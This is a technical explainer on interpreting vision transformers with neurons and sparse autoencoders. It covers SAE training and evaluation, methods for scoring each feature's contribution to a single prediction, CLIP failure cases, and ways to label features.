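In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence, including the examples in *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. In his view, the last layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in the architecture and weak visualization tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

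These vision results come from convolutional networks. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article, that the modern network was ConvNeXt and that Cammarata found that its SAE features respond several times more broadly than the original neurons. His figures for transformers come from language models. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.

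In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also studied language models, looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute different concepts on different inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues also found that MLP neurons in language models give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

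The matter isn't settled even for language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model to zero, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. But they also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

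Nobody seems to have repeated Cammarata's audit on a ViT. The closest test is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), published a few months before his essay. It looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models, including the ViTs OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The researchers ran two models on the same images and matched an MLP neuron in one with an MLP neuron in the other if each one's activations correlated most strongly with the other's. The number of matches grew roughly with the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons had only three to five times as many shared ones. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron in OpenCLIP and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more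 often for shared neurons and less often for the rest.

So larger ViTs probably contain more clean neurons, but muddled ones make up a growing share, near or above half, unless GPT-5.4 overlooked what the images had in common, as Cammarata believes people did with the cats and cars. The dispute is only about neurons inside the MLPs, of which ViT-B/16 has 3,072 per layer. There is less reason to expect each of the residual stream's 768 entries to have its own meaning, because no non-linear function acts on them one at a time. For the dog photograph, the MLP neurons are worth scoring as well as the SAE features, since the neurons require no extra training.

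### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE takes one token's vector x and processes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

The encoder E is a matrix of weights that turns the vector x into a list f of feature activations, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder D holds one direction per feature. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE fails to rebuild.

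If the only goal were a small error, the SAE could use a little of every feature for every token. Training therefore has to enforce sparsity. The older method adds a penalty on the activations, called L1:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the activations in f)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger reconstruction error. The decoder's directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. The top-k method, which Kim and colleagues use, needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero.

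Suppose a token has only two entries and the SAE has learned three features, with offsets of zero and encoder weights equal to the decoder's. The token contains 5 units of fur and nothing else, so x = (4, 3).

| | Fur | Grass | Watermark | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) | – |
| Activations without sparsity | 5 | 1.4 | 3 | (5.12, 5.16) |
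| Activations with top-k, k = 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | (4, 3) |

Without sparsity, the grass and watermark features activate only because their directions overlap with the fur direction, and they make the reconstruction inaccurate. Keeping only the largest activation makes the reconstruction exact. An L1 penalty could also reduce the grass and watermark activations to zero, but it would shrink the fur activation too. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest when the fur activation is 4.5 instead of 5. This shrinkage can distort later estimates of a feature's contribution that rely on its activation.

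Top-k's own drawback is that it allows a patch of plain sky as many features as a patch with a dog's face. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of features can differ from token to token.

### Layer, tokens, dictionary size and data

The contributions of layers and heads show where to train the SAE. If an important head in layer 10 uses information from the dog's face, the SAE should be trained on the patch tokens that enter layer 10. Features in the patch tokens that leave the last layer of ViT-B/16 can't affect the "dog" logit.

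The layer an SAE is trained on also affects which kinds of features it finds. Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer in an ordinary ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other patterns within a patch. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay inside a single patch. Features in later layers responded to objects and their parts, such as animal foreheads. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret, and some represented abstract properties such as the space between two objects.

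Patch tokens are the natural choice for separating fur from grass because the researcher can see which patches activate a feature. Class tokens are closer to the prediction but have no location. Each image also has only one, so the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet give ViT-B/16 1.28 million class tokens, compared with about 250 million patch tokens. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of token in DINOv2. The SAE for class tokens had 3,072 features and kept 96 active, while the one for patch tokens had 8,192 and kept 12 active. This fits the idea that a class token describes the whole image, while a patch token mostly describes one part of it.

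There is no agreed dictionary size. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also used 8,192 features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used 49,152, which is 64 times the length of a token's vector, in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs and related networks for vision models. An SAE of that size has about 75 million weights, almost as many as all of ViT-B/16, but covers only one layer. A dictionary that is too small may merge fur with other textures in one feature, while a very large one may split fur into separate features for long, short and wet fur, each with a small share of fur's effect on the prediction.

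Kim and colleagues also found no consensus on the sparsity level. They tried a range of settings and kept SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), k = 32 worked best for matching images with texts, a different goal from explaining a classification. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that sparsity and a wide dictionary most influence whether a feature has a single meaning.

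Most of these SAEs were trained on ImageNet. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled patch tokens at random, which keeps a batch from being filled with near-identical patches of one image. The training images should include enough examples of the suspected causes. If the agency's watermark appears in only one image out of 100,000, using a feature for it barely reduces the SAE's training loss, so the watermark will probably end up in the reconstruction error.

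### Judging the reconstruction

The most common measure is explained variance, computed over many tokens:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of |x − x̂|²) / (sum of |x − average x|²)

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average token. It is only meaningful alongside L0, the average number of active features per token, because using more features makes reconstruction easier. Another measure is the share of dead features, which never become active and waste capacity. Joseph and colleagues used ghost gradients, an extra training signal for inactive features, to prevent dead features.

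These measures don't show whether the SAE has kept what the model uses. To test that, one inserts the reconstruction into the network in place of the original activation and runs the remaining layers. The usual score compares the resulting loss with the loss after setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Here are some of Joseph and colleagues' results for the residual stream, with layers numbered from 0. The CLIP model here is ViT-B/32, which divides each image into 49 patches.

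| SAE | Layer | Active features per token | Explained variance (%) | Features alive (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP class token, L1 | 0 | 935 | 82 | 4.3 | 100.0 |
| CLIP class token, L1 | 11 | 386 | 65 | 100.0 | 84.2 |
| CLIP class token, top-k | 11 | 64 | 84 | 98.0 | 103.0 |
| CLIP patch tokens, L1 | 10 | 89 | 72 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CLIP patch tokens, L1 | 11 | 829 | 99 | 55.7 | 100.0 |
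| DINO all tokens, L1 | 2 | 812 | 95 | – | 97.7 |

The loss-recovered column compares each reconstruction with setting the whole layer to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. In the DINO example, the score was 97.7% even though the loss rose by 6%, from 1.885 to 2.006. CLIP's patch tokens in layer 11 would get a perfect score with any reconstruction, because they no longer affect the output after the last layer.

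Another problem with CLIP's scores is that its original loss was 6.762, and guessing among 1,000 classes gives 6.908, so there was hardly any loss to recover. Joseph and colleagues probably computed the loss from cosine similarities without the scaling factor that CLIP normally applies. Replacing the last MLP's output with zeros gave a loss of 6.768, and replacing it with the reconstruction gave 6.759, which gives a score of 136%.

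Joseph and colleagues also point out that some SAE reconstructions lowered the model's loss, and suggest that SAEs may remove noise. For the class token in CLIP's last layer, the loss fell from 6.762 to 6.758, which is too small a change to show much. The drop for layer 7 of DINO, from 1.885 to 1.869, is more convincing, but its cause is unknown. If an SAE does improve the model, its features describe a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

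Accuracy before and after the replacement is easier to interpret. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced all the image tokens in a vision-language model with their reconstructions and found that accuracy fell only slightly on three question-answering benchmarks. For a single photograph, the most relevant check is how much the replacement changes the score being explained. If replacing the patch tokens reduces the difference between the "dog" and "sheep" logits from 4 to 1, most of that difference depends on something the SAE has missed. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the reconstruction error as a separate item alongside the features, so that readers can see its influence.

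### How dense vision SAEs are

Joseph and colleagues report that SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small typically use 12 to 74 features per token, while those for CLIP ViT-B/32 use 500 or more per patch, with similar explained variance. Their SAEs trained on all of CLIP's tokens used more than 1,000 features per token in 11 of the 12 layers. They also counted 122,631 features per class token in an SAE that someone else had trained for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator.

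They suggest that images may be inherently denser than text, and that training methods developed for language may not suit vision. They also point out that CLIP ViT-B/32 has about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many, so each patch has to represent a larger share of the input. Dividing 500 features by 20 gives 25, which is in the range for language. But this adjustment assumes that one image and 1,024 tokens of text contain about the same amount of information, which nobody has established.

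Some of the density comes from the training settings. Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for patch tokens used L1 coefficients as low as 10⁻¹², which is practically no penalty. In layer 10, where the coefficient was 10⁻⁴, an average of 89 features were active, compared with 855 in layer 9 and 829 in layer 11, where the coefficients were much lower. The higher penalty also reduced explained variance from 99% to 72%. For class tokens, from layer 7 onwards, top-k SAEs explained more variance with 64 active features than the L1 SAEs did with 386 to 623.

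Vision may still need more features per token than language. Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic features in their top-k SAEs even with k at 64 and 128, and take this as a sign that k should be higher. However, an SAE that uses 1,000 features to describe a vector of 768 numbers hasn't simplified that vector. Even if the 49,152 directions in a dictionary were random, some combination of at most 768 of them, with positive weights, would almost certainly reconstruct any given token exactly. An explained variance of 98% with 1,000 features per token is therefore no evidence that the features are real.

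### Different runs, different features

Because an SAE's weights start out random, two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. In the two-entry example, one run might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) and describe the token (4, 3) as 5 units of fur. Another might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1) and describe it as 4 units of one feature and 3 of another. Only the first description is possible with k = 1. With k = 2, both reconstruct the token perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't favor either. Looser sparsity allows more such alternatives.

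A researcher can measure how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed by training it with several seeds and comparing each decoder direction with its closest match in the other runs. A "fur" feature with no close match in the other runs is a poor basis for explaining the dog photograph, even if the images that activate it most clearly show fur.

Archetypal SAEs, a 2025 design for large vision models, reduce this freedom. They require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so the dictionary can't include directions far from anything the model produces. A relaxed version allows small deviations to improve reconstruction. More agreement between runs makes an explanation easier to reproduce, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the features, because a strict enough constraint would make every run repeat the same mistake.

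### The influence of the backbone

The model that supplies the activations, called the backbone, can matter more than how the SAE is trained. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five ViT-B backbones and scored them on seven measures. The choice of backbone explained over 60% of the variation in five measures, and over 90% in three of those. The SAE settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error.

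The clearest case was the Masked Autoencoder, a ViT that learns by filling in hidden patches. At every setting, its SAE features were no more spatially coherent than chance, whereas the other four backbones gave strongly structured features. If such a model gives scattered features, adjusting the dictionary size and k may not help. Similarly, a good result for a new SAE design tested only on CLIP may be due more to CLIP than to the design.

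Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error and how well the SAE preserves performance on other tasks diverge across backbones, with a rank correlation of −0.70. They conclude that reconstruction error alone is not enough to compare vision SAEs. They also found that features with a more consistent meaning did not predict better fine-grained classification, such as telling similar species apart. For example, a feature that responds to every furry animal might be easy to name but help little in explaining why the model chose one breed over another.

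### Comparing with a random network

SAEs can also find seemingly meaningful features in an untrained network with random weights. This might happen because images and text already have a sparse structure that the random weights preserve, or because the weights create such a structure. Either way, the features would reflect the input more than any computation the model had learned.

Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) compared SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a version with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model scored much higher on all but one measure. This suggests that good measures can detect learning, but Neuronpedia warns that most of its scores are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. In other tests on language models, commonly used averages often failed to distinguish features that reflect learned computation from those that don't.

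The same control is easy to run on a ViT. One can train a second SAE on a copy of the model with randomized weights, using the same settings and images, and have people rate features from both SAEs without knowing which is which. This check matters most in early layers, because even random weights pass on differences in colour and brightness between patches. A feature for green patches could therefore appear in both SAEs, so finding it in the trained model would be weak evidence that the model had learned to associate grass with dogs.

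## Scoring how much each feature contributes to one prediction

An SAE may find dozens of active features in the dog photograph, but the model doesn't necessarily use all of them to predict "dog". *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) therefore separates finding features from scoring their importance to the prediction.

### Six candidate scores

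In this table, a is a feature's activation and y is the output to explain.

| Score | Calculation | Differs between images | Depends on the other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | a | Yes | No |
| Logit lens | Match between the feature's direction and the class | No | No |
| Activation times logit lens | a × logit lens | Yes | No |
| Activation times gradient | a × ∂y/∂a | Yes | At their actual values |
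| Integrated Gradients | a × average of ∂y/∂a as all activations rise from zero | Yes | Along the whole path |
| Ablation | y − (y with a set to zero) | Yes | At their actual values |

The logit lens scores a feature in CLIP's final class token as if the token contained nothing else. It passes the feature's decoder direction through the last LayerNorm and the projection, then takes the cosine similarity between the result and the text vector for "a dog". In an ordinary classifier, the class weights replace the text vector.

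Activation times gradient is a special case of attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023 as a fast substitute for activation patching. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activation and a reference value, and activation times gradient sets that reference to zero. Attribution patching covers all activations with two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). With zero as the reference, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough.

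A made-up example with two features shows how the scores can disagree. Ignoring LayerNorm, suppose that fur has an activation of 3 and points in the same direction as the text "a dog", (1, 0), while grass has an activation of 4 and points along (0, 1). The image vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so its cosine similarity with the text is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Score | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 4 |
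| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Activation times logit lens | 3 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Ablation | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Grass is the most active feature, but it moves the image vector away from the text, so removing it raises their similarity from 0.6 to 1. Grass therefore has a real effect, but the logit lens gives it a score of zero. Activation times gradient gives both grass and fur the right sign but underestimates the effect of removing fur.

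The two gradient scores add up to zero. As with LayerNorm, scaling the whole vector doesn't change its cosine similarity, so the scores of all its parts, including the SAE's offset and reconstruction error, always sum to zero. Activation times gradient therefore doesn't measure a feature's share of the prediction. Holding the vector's length constant, as with the direct contributions of attention heads, gives shares that add up to the cosine similarity. Each feature's share is then its activation times its logit lens value, divided by the length, so fur gets 3/5 = 0.6 and grass gets 0.

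### How the gradient relates to the logit lens

Dreyer and colleagues derived the relation between the two scores for features in CLIP's final class token. Ignoring LayerNorm's bias, they found that

activation × gradient = a × s × (logit lens − y × overlap)

The scaling factor s is the size of the feature's direction relative to that of the whole class token. The overlap is the cosine similarity between the feature's projected direction and the image vector. In the example, s is 0.2 and the overlap for grass is 0.8, so the score for grass is 4 × 0.2 × (0 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ −0.38.

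The subtracted term is large when the image already matches the text well and the feature points in much the same direction as the image vector. If the photograph has several fur-like features, each can match "a dog" closely while adding little to what the others supply, yet the logit lens would rank them all highly.

### Deletion and insertion of features

Dreyer and colleagues tested which score best predicts a feature's influence. They trained top-k SAEs on the final class token of four sizes of CLIP. Each SAE had 30,000 features and kept 64 active at a time. The main test used ViT-L/14 and 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text input.

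In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-scoring features to zero one after another and recorded the similarity after each step. They ran the test once with a separate ranking for each image and once with a ranking averaged over the class. In the insertion test, they started with every feature at zero and restored the highest-scoring ones first. They compared activation times gradient with five other methods, whose areas under the curve are listed below. The ranges cover both versions of the deletion test.

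| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times logit lens | 17–18 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17–18 | 23 |
| Logit lens | 20 | 29 |
| Activation | 19–21 | 20 |
| Random order | 25–26 | 10 |

Activation times gradient scored about 17 in one of the deletion tests, about the same as the two best other methods. Dreyer and colleagues judge it the most faithful of the six methods because, across the tests, it gave the largest drop in similarity and the fastest recovery. Its advantage over activation times logit lens is small for deletion. The differences are larger for insertion, where logit lens alone did better than activation times logit lens. The researchers suggest that when only a few features are present, a feature's match with the text matters more than its strength.

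When Dreyer and colleagues deleted a larger number of features, Integrated Gradients did better than the other scores, but with ten steps it took about ten times as much computation as activation times gradient. Activation alone was unreliable as a score. They concluded from odd results in the first step for the two largest models that some highly active features contribute nothing to the output or even count against it, like grass in the example.

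Rankings averaged over many images depend on the images used. When Dreyer and colleagues computed the averages from 500 random images instead of images of the class, the scores that use activations did much worse, and the plain logit lens performed best. A fur feature is probably inactive in most random images, so its average score would be close to zero no matter how important it is for predicting dogs.

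The six methods did not include full ablation, although it would have taken little compute at this layer. Only the 64 active features need testing, since setting an inactive one to zero changes nothing, and each test repeats only the last LayerNorm, the projection and the cosine similarity. For one photograph, a researcher can compute the exact effect of removing each feature. The gradient becomes necessary when scoring thousands of images or features in earlier layers.

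The deletion test also sets features to zero, which is the change that activation times gradient estimates, so it favours that score over methods that use another reference value. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that deletion-based approaches do not properly measure faithfulness. The deletion results are good evidence for preferring activation times gradient to raw activation, but they don't establish that the features correctly describe what CLIP computes.

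### Most features are unclear, but strong ones less so

A high contribution score is of little use if nobody can tell what the feature responds to. Dreyer and colleagues measured the "clarity" of each feature by taking the 20 images that activate it most and using a separate CLIP model to measure how similar they are. In ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images, and most of these had low clarity.

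Clarity rose with the strength of the activations on those 20 images, with a correlation of 0.75. Activation is one factor in a feature's contribution to a prediction, so the features near the top of the list should be clearer than average. Clarity also rose, though less steeply, with how often a feature was active, which contradicts the common assumption that rarely active features are the most interpretable. However, visual similarity raises the clarity score, so a feature for something abstract, such as the space between two objects, could score low even if it has a single meaning.

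### Failures that the scores uncovered

Dreyer and colleagues also used the scores to look for wrong predictions and the features behind them. For every ImageNet class, they took about 200 training images and computed the mean and standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the similarity with the class name. They then searched for images of other things that CLIP also matched strongly with that name, and calculated

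z = (contribution on this image − mean contribution) / standard deviation

They flagged a feature when its z-score was above 3. Suppose a feature contributes 0.010 on average for pictures of cranes (the birds), with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it contributes 0.020 for a picture of a building site, its z-score is 5, so the feature is worth examining.

After reviewing the flagged features by hand, they had over 220 failure cases in ViT-B/16:

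| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane" as a bird or a machine |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | An object or background that often accompanies the class |
| Text in the image | 21 | Printed letters that resemble the class name |

The wording of the class name causes two thirds of the cases. A building-site crane is a reasonable match for "crane", so the remedy is a better prompt. Using ImageNet's full class names instead of short ones raised CLIP's score for separating true images from misleading ones by 0.135 for words with several meanings and 0.060 for compound nouns, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding phrases such as "an image of a" helped only with text in images. Neither change helped with spurious cues, because rewording "dog" doesn't stop a watermark from affecting the match.

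These counts don't measure how often CLIP fails, because the search selected unusual images with high scores. Dreyer and colleagues also didn't confirm each case by removing the feature and checking that the match disappeared.

A second search, for strongly active features that matched none of about 21,000 class names, found features in ViT-L/14 for image captions, car logos, the letter O and watermarks. This search used each feature's activation, not its contribution to a particular class. It shows that CLIP can represent a watermark like the one in the dog photograph, but the watermark feature's contribution to "dog" would still have to be computed.

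### Red skin and melanoma

In their most thorough case, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for pictures of skin. Two of the most influential features for "non-melanoma" responded to red or pink colour in the background and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average.

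To test whether the classifier used the colour, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red channel of the test images, up to its maximum value. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The test confirms that colour mattered, but because it reddened the whole image, it doesn't separate the effect of red skin around the lesion from that of redness in the lesion itself.

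For the repair, they first looked for the direction of redness in CLIP's vectors. They averaged the vectors of non-melanoma images that strongly activated the red feature, averaged those of images that activated it weakly, and subtracted the second average from the first. Then they trained a new classifier after shifting each training vector along this direction by a random amount:

new vector = old vector + 0.5 × (p − 0.5) × redness direction

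where p is a random number between 0 and 1. Since the shift had nothing to do with the diagnosis, redness became a less useful cue. Under the same doubling of red, melanoma accuracy now fell by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

The red feature's influence also shrank and reversed, so the feature counted slightly in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this medically valid if the feature responds to the lesion alone, because some melanomas are red. The repair changes only the classifier, so CLIP's vectors still encode redness, and another classifier trained on them could learn to use it.

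### Features that only matter together

All the scores assign influence to one feature at a time, which works poorly when several features have the same effect on the output. In the earlier example where fur and face shape each have an activation of 1 and the output is min(1, fur + face), ablation gives both features a score of 0. Activation times gradient also gives both 0, because the output is flat at that point. Integrated Gradients raises both activations from zero together. The output grows for the first half of the path and is flat afterwards, so each feature gets 0.5, and the scores add up to the output of 1.

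Another option is the Sobol index, which the method CRAFT uses. One multiplies every activation by a separate random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. A feature's index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every random number except its own were fixed. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* explains that the index includes the feature's interactions of every order with the others. In the example, fur and face each get 0.6, and the total exceeds 1 because their interaction counts towards both.

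A high Sobol index still doesn't identify which other features a feature interacts with, which requires scores for pairs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller et al., 2025) derives such scores for pairs of a caption part and an image region. The paper found that CLIP matches words to regions in fine detail, but how well it does so varies widely between kinds of object. The same idea could in principle apply to pairs of image features, but 64 active features already give 2,016 pairs to score.

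### Scoring features in earlier layers

The final class token is the easiest place to score features. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* proves that activation times gradient, Integrated Gradients and ablation are all optimal for the deletion and insertion tests when a network's last step is linear. LayerNorm and cosine similarity make CLIP's last step slightly nonlinear, but it is close enough to linear that the leading scores performed alike in the deletion test. The same paper compared eight scoring methods at four depths of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and found that they generally became less faithful further from the output.

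Some causes are also hard to separate at the final class token. The token has no location, so a score for "fur" there can't distinguish fur on the dog's face from a furry rug behind it. By the last layer, the network may also have combined fur, ears and muzzle into a single "dog" feature, which would score highly for the "dog" logit but explain almost nothing. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layer may miss what happens earlier.

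Computing a heatmap for the feature itself can recover a location. Han and colleagues do this by treating the feature's activation as the output to explain. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients in the same way, with 50 to 300 steps from a black image to the real one. However, scoring features in the patch tokens of an earlier layer is a more direct way to separate fur from grass.

The calculation there is simple. Backpropagation from the "dog" logit gives a gradient vector g for each token, and a feature with decoder direction d has

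score at one token = a × (g · d)

For the token (4, 3) from the earlier SAE example, fur had an activation of 5 and a direction of (0.8, 0.6). If g is (0.5, −0.25), the dot product of g with that direction is 0.25, so fur's score is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The dot product of g with the reconstruction error also shows how much of the estimated effect the SAE has missed. With 64 active features in each of ViT-B/16's 197 tokens, one backward pass gives all 12,608 scores. Ablating each feature at each token would take 12,608 partial runs of the network.

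The logit lens is a poor substitute in these layers because it covers only the direct path from a feature to the output. It misses effects that pass through later attention heads, such as the effects Gandelsman and colleagues measured for CLIP's neurons. In an ordinary ViT, a patch token has no direct path to the logit.

The gradient follows the indirect paths, but with larger errors. Suppose a fur feature causes one head to put 99% of the class token's attention on a single patch, and removing the feature would lower that patch's attention score by 4.6. The attention weight would fall from 0.99 to about 0.50, but the gradient estimate is 0.94. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α). Here the other patches share the remaining 1% of attention, so the required change is log(100), or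 about 4.6.

How much this matters depends on how much of a feature's effect comes from redirecting attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* also ran activation patching with the attention weights held fixed, and found that 90% of the effect remained. That experiment replaced a whole activation vector, so a single feature could still act mainly through attention.

*AtP* describes cancellation as another source of error. A feature might raise the logit by 3.0 through one head and lower it by 2.8 through another, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient underestimates the first effect by 10%, the total becomes −0.1, and a feature that helped the prediction appears to have hurt it. A feature with a score near zero may therefore still be important.

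There is little evidence yet on how well feature scores work in the middle of a ViT. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that researchers still consider whether the gradient estimate is adequate an open problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* applied attribution patching to models that process both images and text, and identified a few heads as the drivers of spatial features. A second scoring method picked mostly the same heads, but agreement between two scoring methods is weaker evidence than agreement with exact ablation.

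*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) backpropagates from the activation of one SAE feature in the class token rather than from the prediction, which gives the gradient a shorter path to the patches. It keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total gradient size, then scores the SAE features in those patches and selects the highest-scoring ones. For the dog photograph, one could first find the class-token features that contribute most to "dog" and then apply this method to each of them. If the top feature meant only "dog", its highest-scoring patch features might still distinguish fur from grass.

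A few exact measurements can also be used to correct the estimates. Guided-AP, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* cites as related work, learns the systematic errors of attribution patching from a small number of real patching runs and adjusts the remaining estimates. Even without this correction, ablating a few dozen features from across the full range of scores and comparing the results with the estimates shows whether the ranking is reliable for that layer. The sample needs to include some low-scoring features to reveal features whose effects the gradient missed.

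## Working out what an influential feature represents

Scoring produces entries such as "feature 4,127, active on the dog's cheek, raises the logit by 1.2". To find out what feature 4,127 responds to, most researchers look at other images that activate it.

### From top examples to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE on a large set of images and record the feature's activation at every token.
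2. Reduce the activations to one number per image, usually the average or the maximum over patches, and collect the images with the highest numbers.
3. Mark the patches where the feature is active, look for what they share, and write a label.
4. Use the label to predict the feature's activation on new images, and compare the prediction with the real activation.

An SAE has thousands of features, so a vision-language model often writes the labels. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gave two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, the five images with the highest average activation for each feature. One version hid the inactive patches, and the other overlaid the activations as a heatmap. To test a label, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how often these activated the feature more than random ImageNet pictures did. For Gemma 3's labels,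 this happened 72% of the time with hidden patches and 79% with heatmaps, where 50% is chance.

That test is easy to pass. A generated picture of a dog will usually activate the feature more strongly than a random picture, whether the feature responds to fur, floppy ears or wet noses, so the label "dog" would pass for all three. A stricter test uses images that distinguish these possibilities, such as a furry rug and a hairless dog.

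### What the top examples hide

If a feature is active on 10,000 images, the five that activate it most strongly may not be typical. They might all show golden fur, while dry grass activates the feature half as strongly. The label "fur" would fit those five images, but if the feature is at half strength in the dog photograph, grass could be the cause. It therefore helps to look at images with about the same activation as the photograph being explained, and at similar images in which the feature is inactive.

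*From Activation to Intervention* measured how much such comparisons help. For each of 1,000 features, the researchers chose five pairs of images that had similar embeddings but very different activations of the feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then predicted which image in each pair activated the feature more. These are its accuracies (in %) for features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2:

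| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus altered images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The text labels for bird features were of little use for distinguishing similar images, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6-Terra had written the labels from the top-activating images, and it did better with those images than with the labels. Adding low-activation images improved accuracy by about 6 points on birds and cars.

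The researchers made the altered images by raising or lowering the feature in the patch tokens, then using a trained decoder to turn the tokens back into a picture. One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white. However, for features in patch tokens, the measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

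Top images can also lead to a label for the wrong object. A grass feature, for example, could be labelled "dog" if its top images all show dogs on lawns. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* compared labels from top images with labels from steering, in which the researchers add a feature's direction to the tokens of a blank white image and ask the vision-language model to describe the image. They examined the 300 features for which the two labels differed most in how well they matched the active region. When the top images were shown with heatmaps, 125 features that steering had identified as background received an animal label. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3. One feature for thin, tangled branches had been labelled "bird perched on a branch".

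For Gemma 3, heatmaps produced more of these errors but did better on the generated-image test. This may be because an image generated from a wrong label can still activate the feature. For example, a generated picture of a bird on a branch would also activate a feature that represents branches.

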